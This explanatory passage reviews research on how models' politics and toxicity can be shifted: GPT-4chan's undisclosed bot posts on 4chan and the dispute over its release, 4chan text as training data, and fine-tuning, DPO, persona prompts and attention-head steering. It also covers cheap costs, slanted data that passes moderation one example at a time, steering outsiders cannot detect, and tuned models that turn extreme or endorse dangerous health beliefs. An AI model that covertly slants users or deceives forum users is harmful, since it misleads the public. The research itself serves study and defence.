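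A remake of GPT-4chan, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, gave the opposite result. Its developers trained a newer model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on over 2 million threads from the same dataset. The model's score fell from 56.33 to 48.54 on a TruthfulQA measure that isn't comparable with Kilcher's 0.225. The developers blame exposure to conspiracy theories and satire. But the model also got worse on nine of the other ten tests of general knowledge, reasoning, maths and science. Its largest drop, 8.52 points, was in maths, where conspiracy theories are an unlikely cause of errors. General forgetting would explain both TruthfulQA results, since GPT-J could have lost misconceptions while Qwen lost some of its larger stock of correct answers.

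### The dispute over the release

Kilcher put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, along with code for running it on a server. He had contacted the company beforehand about how to release it, but Hugging Face did not yet have a feature for restricting access.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected within hours of the video that anyone could download the model. She wrote in the discussion KCramer had started that there was nothing wrong with making and testing such a model. She proposed controlling access with the system that hospitals and universities use for sensitive medical data, in which researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

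Hugging Face at first decided to leave the model up. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he thought the model could help researchers study toxic forums and the limits of existing benchmarks. His conditions were that Kilcher's page and video clearly warn about the model's problems and that the company disable the box that let visitors try the model on the page.

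Several commenters replied that this restricted the wrong thing, because someone who wants to flood a forum needs a copy of the model, not a text box on a website. On 7 June, Hugging Face rushed out a new gating feature, which limited who could download the model, and soon afterwards it disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times and some had posted copies elsewhere, and Hugging Face had no way to recall any of them.

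On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan. Liang and Reich (2022) accept that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. But they say that Kilcher deceptively posted over 30,000 messages without identifying the author as a bot, and that his actions "deserve censure". By 5 July the statement had 360 signatories, including Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped to build the dataset, and Kurenkov.

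Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* treats the statement as a pile-on against a single independent researcher. Vee agrees with much of the criticism of Kilcher but doubts that there is an "AI community" whose norms could bind him. Kilcher worked outside any university, so no ethics board had authority over his work. He also used a free model, dataset and hosting site, and Vee asks whether the people who supplied them share some of the responsibility.

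Before the statement appeared, Kilcher had defended himself by challenging Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm from public access to GPT-4chan that would be impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He also noted that he had not released the code for his bots. He called the posting a prank and said that users of /pol/ expect bots and vile language.

Among the critics, Kurenkov argued that GPT-4chan makes abuse easier even if it makes nothing new possible, because it is already tuned to produce hate speech. Kilcher had spent about three months on the project, and anyone who downloaded the model could skip most of that work. Kurenkov also compared demanding proof of harm to publishing a malware kit and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had reported an attack. Anna Rogers, another researcher, likened the effects of hateful posts to those of passive smoking, where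 the damage builds up and is hard to trace to one source. Roman Ring of DeepMind thought the bots had reinforced 4chan's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge.

Kilcher conceded that releasing information always has some effect but doubted that the effect was significant in this case. No critic in these exchanges documented a case of harm, and Kilcher had no data showing that users were unaffected. His test is still too strict, because a tool can increase abuse by making it easier, even if a determined person could have managed without it. The objection that he experimented on people without their consent holds whether or not he hurt any of them.

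The research benefits were real but modest. ykilcher's page suggests using GPT-4chan to detect toxic text by comparing how probable a passage is under the tuned model and under the original:

score = log p(text | GPT-4chan) − log p(text | GPT-J)

A high score means the passage is more typical of /pol/ than of GPT-J's broader training text. Kilcher calls early results promising. The method would probably also flag harmless slang such as "anon", the board's word for an anonymous user, because it measures resemblance to the forum rather than hatred. This kind of research doesn't require a public download. Kilcher asked researchers to contact him for the logs of his bots' conversations, and Kurenkov points out that he could have shared the model the same way.

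People were already worried about automated propaganda before GPT-4chan. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to automate abuse and misleading news. Later that year, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings to study whether extremists could use such models to generate propaganda. Kilcher's experiment differed because he had his model post on a real forum and then made it freely available.

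Yotsuba's developers appear to have learned from the dispute. They give access only to researchers and safety teams they can verify, and their licence forbids showing the model's output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it.

### 4chan text as training data

Developers of general-purpose models usually try to filter out text like /pol/'s. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is wise. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch. Each version used the same amount of clean web text, with text from Papasavva and colleagues' dataset added to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of 5%.

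As expected, base models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. But they were better at recognising toxicity, and methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. The benefit from steering the model peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the data. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100 (lower is better), on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hostile statements about minorities.

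| Treatment after training | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference tuning | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering changes a model's internal calculations while it writes. At each step, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers find the direction that best separates toxic from harmless text, then shift the numbers toward the harmless side.

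This works badly if the toxicity direction overlaps with others. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction for concept i, and vⱼ is the same for another concept. The measure is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. As an invented example, suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also push it 8 units away from informality, and it would start to sound stiff. In experiments with tiny models and artificial data, Li and colleagues found that a pattern became less entangled as it became more common in training. They think that training on 4chan text likewise gives the model a clearer concept of toxicity, which is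 easier to suppress.

Strong steering made the model trained on 10% 4chan text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model under the same treatment. Weak steering had very little effect on prediction, and the weakly steered 10% model was still less toxic on ToxiGen than the strongly steered clean model. On a second set of prompts, though, the strongly steered clean model was less toxic, at 13.33 against 20.09. The study used a model with only a billion parameters, and Li and colleagues say developers should work out the right proportion of toxic training data for themselves.

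None of this shows that GPT-4chan was a good product. Li and colleagues mixed a small share of forum posts into a model's early training and then corrected its behaviour. Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on the forum last and did not correct its behaviour afterwards, so its output stayed close to the board's posts.

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite /pol/ discussions to remove the toxic language while keeping the rest. A model trained on the rewritten text still learned facts from the original posts. A developer could use this method to tune a chatbot to what a community knows without copying its abuse, but whoever wrote the rewriting instructions would decide which of the community's opinions count as abuse.

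## How little data and money does it take to shift a model's politics?

Rozado fine-tuned the 2024 version of RightWingGPT on 6.8 million tokens, at a list price of about $109. Other researchers have since shifted models with a few thousand short examples, and later with a few dozen. Some used only prompts, or adjusted a model's internal calculations without training it. All of these methods can get a model to take sides. The size of the shift is harder to judge, because several teams show it only on charts and the rest use different tests.

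### PoliTune

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used a language model to do most of the work that Rozado had done by hand. They tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old, so their results are of historical interest. Their method still applies to any model that people can download.

They started with social media posts. For the right they used Truth Social, a network with a mostly conservative audience, and for the left they used Democratic-leaning forums from the Reddit Politosphere, a collection of political discussions on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded each post from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the post had no political content, a 1 meant it belonged to the other side, and a 2 or 3 meant it expressed the desired ideology.

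For each selected post, Llama 3 70B then wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning training pairs. But many of the posts were rambling or badly written, and a model trained on them would learn to write the same way. So Agiza and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B write two new answers to an instruction, one in line with the desired ideology and one against it. They made 2,800 of these sets for the right and 2,300 for the left.

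One right-leaning training set includes a question about how to check that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. Training on this example therefore pushes the model towards conservative sources and also away from cross-checking.

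### How preference tuning uses the pairs

Agiza and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. For each pair, the software computes this loss:

L(θ) = − log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺ | x; θ) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x; θ) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model being trained, with weights θ, assigns an answer the probability p, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it the probability p₀. The first fraction is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer, and the second is the corresponding factor for the rejected answer. The difference between their logarithms measures how much training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

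The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how large the gap must become before the loss levels off. A small β lets the model move far from the frozen copy, and PoliTune set β to 0.1.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes a right-wing answer ten times as likely as before and a left-wing one a tenth as likely (these figures are invented). The gap is now 4.61. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.46, σ turns this into 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. The loss is still well above zero, so training would continue to widen the gap.

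The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further.

### What PoliTune measured

The training used LoRA and ran on a single data-centre GPU. At intervals, Agiza and colleagues had GPT-4 score the models' replies to a short list of prompts on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). They also used a script to enter the models' answers into the Political Compass Test.

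Training on the unstructured posts did little to produce the intended slant. Preference tuning and training on instructions paired with posts both moved the models towards the chosen side. The right-tuned Llama model's scores approached 20. The paper plots these shifts but does not give their size in the text.

The GPT-4 scores rest on only four distinct prompts, because two of the five listed are identical. The four cover the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. A model could score 20 by praising Trump and calling itself a conservative, even if its answers on taxes and healthcare were inconsistent.

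Some of the sample answers suggest that the models learned a side's language better than its positions. A Mistral model tuned on left-leaning posts called itself a libertarian. The preference-tuned Llama model wrote fluently about stagnant wages and a fairer economy to argue that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view more common on the right. These are only a few examples, but a judge that looks for partisan vocabulary could easily miss this kind of mismatch.

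### From two sides to many

In the 2023 project OpinionGPT, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik fine-tuned a model on answers written by members of 11 groups, defined by politics, region, gender or age. Visitors to a website could ask the model a question, have it answer as several of the groups, and compare the answers side by side. The project showed how the groups' answers differ, but it did not establish how little training a political shift requires.

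Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos presented a more demanding test in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, a 2025 conference paper. They tried to give Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024, five distinct American political positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right.

The training data came from the public statements of 447 politicians. The team placed each politician using a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on which members of Congress sponsor one another's bills, and sorted the scores into five clusters. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and added matching questions, which gave between 2,093 and 6,843 question-and-answer pairs per position. The team also trained the models to rank statements, complete sentences from party manifestos and classify bills. Training took two epochs with LoRA on a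 GPU with only 16 gigabytes of memory.

The Cyprus team compared fine-tuning with prompting, which neither Rozado nor Agiza and colleagues did. On the Political Compass Test, the average gap between the progressive-left and centrist models was 2.44 points when a prompt named the position and 7.38 points after fine-tuning without such a prompt. On another test, which runs from −100 to 100, the gap between the two extremes was 4.2 points with prompting and 28.5 with fine-tuning. Adding the prompt to the fine-tuned models made little further difference.

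Neighbouring positions were much harder to separate. The progressive-left and left-wing models differed by about one point on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, and the two right-wing models by about 1.9, but neither difference was statistically significant. A few thousand examples were enough to make a model recognisably left or right, but not to reproduce the differences within each side.

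The comparison may also understate how well prompting works. Paschalides and colleagues describe the prompted models as base models, and a conversational model would probably have followed the prompt better.

Fine-tuning did less well in their own voting experiment. The models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the team scored the models on the same scale as the politicians. The figures below are the distances between the progressive-left and conservative-right versions of each model.

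| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned only |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Prompting separated the extremes more than fine-tuning did in all three cases. One reason may be that the models saw the party of each bill's sponsor, so a prompted model could simply support its own side. A wide separation is also not necessarily accurate. The paper counts a score as a good match if it falls within one standard deviation of the average for real politicians in that position. By that rule, prompting and fine-tuning each matched 7 of the 15 combinations of model and position. The paper's table marks 13 fine-tuned results and 8 prompted ones as matches, evidently by a looser rule. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the questionnaires, but not when the models had to apply their politics to legislation.

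### Can a few dozen examples be enough?

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used the smallest training sets. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, they claim that two to three dozen instruction pairs can shift a model's political alignment. They fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small conversational model. The left-wing Llama was trained on 16 examples and the right-wing one on 33, each with an answer of one or two sentences. The sets for GPT-3.5 were slightly smaller, but the paper does not give their exact size.

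Wachter and colleagues used very little data but trained their models heavily on it. The Llama models trained for 20 epochs, so the left-wing version processed each of its 16 examples 20 times. The LoRA set-up also trained about 28% of the model's parameters, far more than LoRA normally does.

The team then collected open-ended replies to 105 political statements, 105 times per model. Another language model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or marked it as declining to answer. The analysis used item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that gives more weight to the most informative questions. For refusals, the standard form of the model is:

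probability of declining statement i = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(s − bᵢ)))

Here, s is the chatbot's general tendency to decline. The threshold bᵢ is the level of s at which the chatbot declines statement i half the time, and aᵢ measures how sharply the statement separates cautious chatbots from outspoken ones. A second calculation places the replies that take a side on a left–right scale.

The clearest result was a collapse in refusals.

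| Model | Replies that declined to take a position |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 92.55% |
| Left GPT-3.5 | 0.42% |
| Right GPT-3.5 | 1.66% |
| Original Llama | 55.02% |
| Left Llama | 3.54% |
| Right Llama | 12.56% |

A few dozen examples can make a reticent model take political positions. The evidence that the examples also determine which positions it takes is less precise. A chart of left–right scores shows the tuned models on either side of the originals, as intended, but the paper gives no figures for how far they moved.

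The test also stayed close to the training material. The training examples covered the 12 topics of a psychological scale of social and economic conservatism, and the 105 test statements were based on the same scale. A model trained on an answer opposing abortion has generalized only a little if it also opposes abortion in a differently worded statement. Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study. Its results indicate that a few dozen examples can make a model outspoken and give it a political leaning on familiar subjects, but nobody has shown that they give it a full political outlook.

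### Changing a model's politics with a prompt

Prompting needs no training data. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested prompting on seven open conversational models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model to respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. They then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each person's description and repeated the test.

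The table shows how far the label moved the average score on each axis, which runs from −10 to 10. Positive numbers are shifts towards the economic right or authoritarianism.

| Model | Economic, right label | Social, right label | Economic, left label | Social, left label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
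| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label worked on every model. The left-libertarian label made every model more libertarian, but it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right with this label than with the right-authoritarian one. The word "libertarian" may have caused the rightward shift, since in American politics it usually describes people who want low taxes and free markets.

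Even descriptions without an added label shifted the models' answers. The answers were generally further right on economics when the invented person worked in business, and further left when the person was interested in history. But some of the descriptions mentioned politics, so occupation or interests may not explain the whole difference.

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts that told a model to take a left or right position had little effect on most of them, and a longer version with positions on nine topics did no better.

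Putting example questions and partisan answers in the user's message worked better. Four examples on subjects such as gun control and healthcare produced substantial shifts, mostly on economic questions, and the shifts grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the test questions, so that "yes" favoured the opposite position. A model whose politics had shifted should have reversed its answers, but most of the models, except Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, moved in the wrong direction. The team suspects that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. Whatever the cause, an apparent political shift can partly reflect how a model handles a type of question. The other experiments described here did not include this check, so their questionnaire scores are less reliable.

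### Steering attention heads

Researchers can also change a model's politics while it generates text, without training it or giving it a partisan prompt. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues did this in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) by altering attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier words in the text. Their method resembles the steering that made models trained partly on 4chan text less toxic.

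An attention head outputs a list of numbers. The researchers average this list over text from one political class, do the same for the opposing class, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean output for class A − mean output for class B

While the model writes, the software pushes the head's output along v to favour class A, or in the opposite direction to favour class B. The weights stay the same, and an operator can switch the effect off at any time. Gurgurov and colleagues report that this reliably shifted Political Compass results in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish.

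The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it. The company running the chatbot could, and an outsider would find no partisan instruction in the system prompt and no change in the weights.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Models | Data or cue | Method | Measure | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agiza and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 9,000–11,000 posts with instructions, or 2,300–2,800 preference pairs | LoRA, with supervised fine-tuning or DPO | GPT-4 score, Political Compass | Towards the chosen side; right-tuned Llama near 20 out of 20 |
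| Paschalides and colleagues, 2025 | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 2,093–6,843 answers per position, plus other tasks | LoRA | Four political tests, statement rankings, 1,000 bills | Gap between progressive left and centre on the Political Compass: 7.38 points, against 2.44 with prompts |
| Wachter and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-3.5 | 16 or 33 pairs for Llama, slightly fewer for GPT-3.5 | LoRA for Llama, OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 | 105 statements, open replies | Refusals down from 55% to 4–13% (Llama) and from 93% to under 2% (GPT-3.5) |
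| Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025 | Seven models, 7B–72B | A two-word label | Persona prompt | Political Compass | Right label: 1.4–5.6 points on economics, 1.4–7.2 on social questions |
| Bianchi and colleagues, 2026 | Small open models, two larger ones and several from OpenAI | One to nine answered questions | Examples in the user's message | 200 yes-or-no questions and their reversals | Clearest in GPT-5 mini and nano |
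| Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025 | Open conversational models | Text from two opposing classes | Steering attention heads | Political Compass | Towards the chosen side in five languages |

The rows can't be ranked by effectiveness because they measure different things. A seven-point gap between two fine-tuned models isn't comparable to a seven-point shift in one prompted model, and a fall in refusals doesn't measure movement on a political scale. A fair comparison would apply every method to the same conversational model and use the same questions each time, including reversed ones.

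### Is it easier to move a model right than left?

In the persona experiment, the right-wing label produced the larger shift in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Much of this difference is probably because the models' answers were mostly left-libertarian without a label, which left more room to shift in the other direction.

The average conversational model in Rozado's 2024 study scored −3.69 on economics, so it could move at most 6.31 points to the left but 13.69 to the right, about twice as far. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.6 times as far on economics with the "right-authoritarian" label as with the "left-libertarian" one, so the limited room on the left may not fully explain the difference. The labels themselves could also contribute, if "right-authoritarian" suggests a more extreme person than "left-libertarian" does.

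Fine-tuning shows no consistent asymmetry between left and right. Rozado described his left and right models as moving symmetrically, and PoliTune worked in both directions. Wachter and colleagues had mixed results. Their right-wing GPT-3.5 did best after five epochs and their left-wing one after ten, which might suggest that the right was easier, but their right-wing Llama declined to answer more than three times as often as the left-wing one, despite having twice as many training examples. These differences could easily be due to the particular training examples used.

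### Do larger or newer models resist more?

Persona prompts shifted the larger Llama and Qwen models more than the smaller ones. A right-wing label moved Llama 3.1 8B by 3.71 points on the social axis and the 70B Llama model by 7.18. For Qwen 2.5, the shift rose from 1.36 points in the 7B model to 6.88 in the 72B model. Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger models tend to start further towards the libertarian left, which gives them more room to move right. Larger models are probably also better at working out what a label implies for each of 62 statements.

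It is risky to call a model resistant, because one that hardly moves with one kind of political cue may still be easy to move with another. Llama 3.3 70B moved by 5 to 7 points when Bernardelle and colleagues gave it a right-authoritarian persona, but it hardly moved when Bianchi and colleagues gave it nine partisan examples in English. The two teams used different cues, questions and answer formats, and any of these could explain the different results.

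There is no sign that newer models are harder to steer, either. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, both from 2025, were among the most adaptable models Bianchi and colleagues tested, and they adapted in all six languages. This may be because they follow instructions better. Training a model to pick up on what users want also makes it more responsive to users who want partisan answers.

These findings concern prompting. The fine-tuning experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters and one commercial model, GPT-3.5, so they can't show whether a large model from 2026 would need more or fewer examples. A larger model might learn a pattern from fewer examples, or its more extensive safety training might be harder to overwrite.

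### What does it cost now?

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so someone starting today would probably rent a GPU and tune an open model. Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about $2 per GPU per hour.

A rough calculation shows what that means for an experiment like PoliTune. Assume that each answer in its 2,800 right-leaning pairs has 200 tokens, which makes about 1.1 million tokens in all. DPO with LoRA takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through the data with an 8-billion-parameter model needs:

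6 × 8 billion × 1.1 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ operations

A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would finish one pass through the training data in about 18 minutes. Ten passes would take about three hours and cost about $6. Running the 70-billion-parameter model that filtered the posts and wrote the answers could well cost more than the training.

Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen examples costs very little. At the 2023 price of $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, training for ten epochs on 33 examples of 150 tokens each would cost about 40 cents. Wachter and colleagues report spending less than $10 on OpenAI's models.

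At these prices, a hobbyist can afford as many training runs as a political party. The remaining expense is the labour of choosing the examples and testing the result. A chatbot that is merely outspoken needs little of that work, but the Cyprus results suggest that one able to tell a progressive from a mainstream Democrat would need considerably more.

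## What else changes when a model is given an ideology?

A model fine-tuned on conservative answers about taxes may also give more conservative answers about prisons, even if none of the training examples mentioned prisons. Researchers have to train a model on one subject and question it about others to measure this ideological generalisation. Rozado did not do this with RightWingGPT.

### Training on one topic

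This line of research started with *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024). Chen, He and colleagues built a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, economics, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five.

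GPT-4 labelled the tuned models' replies as left, neutral or right, which gave a score for each topic:

S = share of right-leaning replies − share of left-leaning replies

The score runs from −1 to 1, so training can shift it by at most 2. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 both moved in the intended direction on most topics, including those they were not trained on. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. It also moved further than Llama 2.

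A hundred examples on one topic were often enough to shift a model's answers on others. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, Llama 2 scored close to −1 on economics and race, and its score on immigration fell from roughly neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on economics and race but hardly at all on immigration. Partisan answers still shifted the model substantially when Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 of them into Alpaca's 52,000 general examples, where they made up only about 2% of the data.

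GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so it might have been detecting its own partisan phrases. Chen and colleagues checked this with the Political Compass Test, and the models moved in the same directions. A bigger worry is that their template for generating answers asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology". This requires the model to give a partisan answer, and training on any partisan topic could change which side it takes. The spread might be smaller when users ask ordinary questions.

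### From economics to criminal justice

The workshop paper *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used ordinary questions and much less openly partisan training data. For each of 200 economics questions, the researchers prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer focuses on the economic cost of taxing capital and the left-leaning one on how concentrated wealth is. They checked by keyword search and by hand that the data stayed on economics, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers for four epochs.

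To measure the effect, they compared each tuned model with the original:

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

Here p is a question and s̄ₖ is the average score of a model's answers on dimension k, such as social values. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative Δ is a shift to the right. The *breadth* of generalisation is the range of topics outside the training data on which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

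The second measure, *amplification*, is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than few-shot prompting (putting a few examples in the prompt) does. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws of examples.

| Topic | Right, fine-tuned | Right, prompted | Left, fine-tuned | Left, prompted |
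|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Average of ten topics outside economics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

The bottom row averages the paper's figures for individual topics. Fine-tuning moved the models in the intended direction on all ten topics, which also included medicine, education and history before 1900. It had smaller effects on answers about everyday matters such as holiday plans and food. Answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, so the training did not simply push every answer in one direction.

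On economics, prompting worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced about 70% of the fine-tuned shift, but right-leaning ones produced almost none, and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly left. Graham and colleagues suggest using prompts as a low-compute preview of which way fine-tuning will push a model. Their figures support this much better for the left-leaning data than for the right-leaning data. The prompted model also saw only five examples, while the fine-tuned one trained on 200, so some of the amplification may come from the extra examples.

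The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.11 on criminal justice, more than a third of the shift that the right-leaning answers caused. Even when presented evenly, economics seems to have some right-wing associations for a model that starts out left of centre.

### How well the result holds up

GPT-4.1 was judging other versions of itself, so Graham and colleagues added two tests that needed no judge. In the first, the models chose between a left-wing and a right-wing option on 159 questions. The right-tuned model chose the left-wing option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-tuned model 84%.

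The second compared the models' answers with those of Americans on 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The original GPT-4.1 was somewhat closer to Democrats than to Republicans, with a gap of 0.047. Left-leaning training widened the gap to 0.072, and right-leaning training cut it to 0.008. The right-tuned model moved closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats. The left-tuned and right-tuned models differed most on gun policy and hardly at all on race or trust in science.

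The results were weaker on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved its score by +0.09 and training on right-leaning ones moved it by −0.04, but training on balanced answers moved it even further right, by −0.06. The judge's scores therefore don't show that the right-wing slant caused Gemma's rightward shift. The forced-choice test did show a difference between the balanced and right-leaning models. The original model made left-wing choices 39% of the time, compared with 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training.

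Adding an equal number of neutral examples, on subjects such as programming, roughly halved the shift in the left-tuned GPT-4.1. It nearly eliminated the shift in the right-tuned model, leaving a significant change on only two of the ten topics. The 2024 experiment, whose 2% result sounds more alarming, used five times as many partisan examples, and they were openly political. Graham and colleagues also trained only one GPT-4.1 model on each dataset, so their margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

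### Workplace advice, finance and food safety

Few companies would fine-tune a model on 200 one-sided essays about tax, so Graham and colleagues built smaller datasets that resemble ordinary commercial ones. Two contained 62 questions each on practical business and finance, one slanted left and the other right. Another had 50 questions about workplace policy, answered in the style of a human resources consultant who emphasises diversity and inclusion. When asked about bringing everyone back to the office, for example, the consultant warns about the burden on carers and disabled staff.

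The finance datasets produced about three-quarters of the average shift from the academic economics data. The workplace dataset moved the model left by 0.15, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did, though it had only a quarter as many examples. An employer could easily collect such answers without any political aim and end up with a model that leans left on criminal justice.

Graham and colleagues describe their data as "moderation-passing" but don't report testing it separately with a moderation system. OpenAI's fine-tuning service evidently accepted the files, as it had accepted Rozado's. Most of the answers are defensible individually and contain no slurs or conspiracy theories, so a filter that checks examples one at a time has little reason to reject them. The slant is visible only in the set as a whole.

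The food-safety experiment replaced left and right with science and pseudoscience. The team wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions. The first set was accurate, the second reworded the first in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the third contained false claims. The team then tested the models on 40 messages from users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as stopping a necessary medicine. A judge scored each reply from 0 (endorsing the belief) to 1 (firmly opposing it).

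The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.74. The model trained on false claims scored 0.10, and the one trained on accurate answers in a wellness voice scored 0.58. A model trained on 50 pieces of supplement marketing, whose claims all had some research behind them, scored 0.59. So a change of tone alone made the model more indulgent towards false health beliefs. The wellness voice also raised the model's credulity score on questions about hobbies by 0.27, so this shift was less selective than the one from economics.

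### Extreme answers

Some of the tuned models produced statements that went well beyond ordinary partisan opinion and were not in the training data. The right-tuned economics model produced claims about inherited differences between ethnic groups, and the left-tuned one produced a defense of political violence when asked to make the strongest case for revolution.

Many of the test prompts were likely to draw extreme answers, so Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The judge marked 28% of the right-tuned model's answers as extreme, compared with 1% of the left-tuned model's and none of the original or balanced models'. The highest rate among the political models was 51%, from one trained on 100 short answers about music by a persona who likes country songs and dislikes hip-hop.

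These figures do not show that right-wing training is more dangerous than left-wing training, because all eight questions concern ethnic groups, immigration, gender or sexuality, where extreme right-wing views are likely to surface. A question about landlords or billionaires would give an extreme left-wing model more opportunity to express extreme views.

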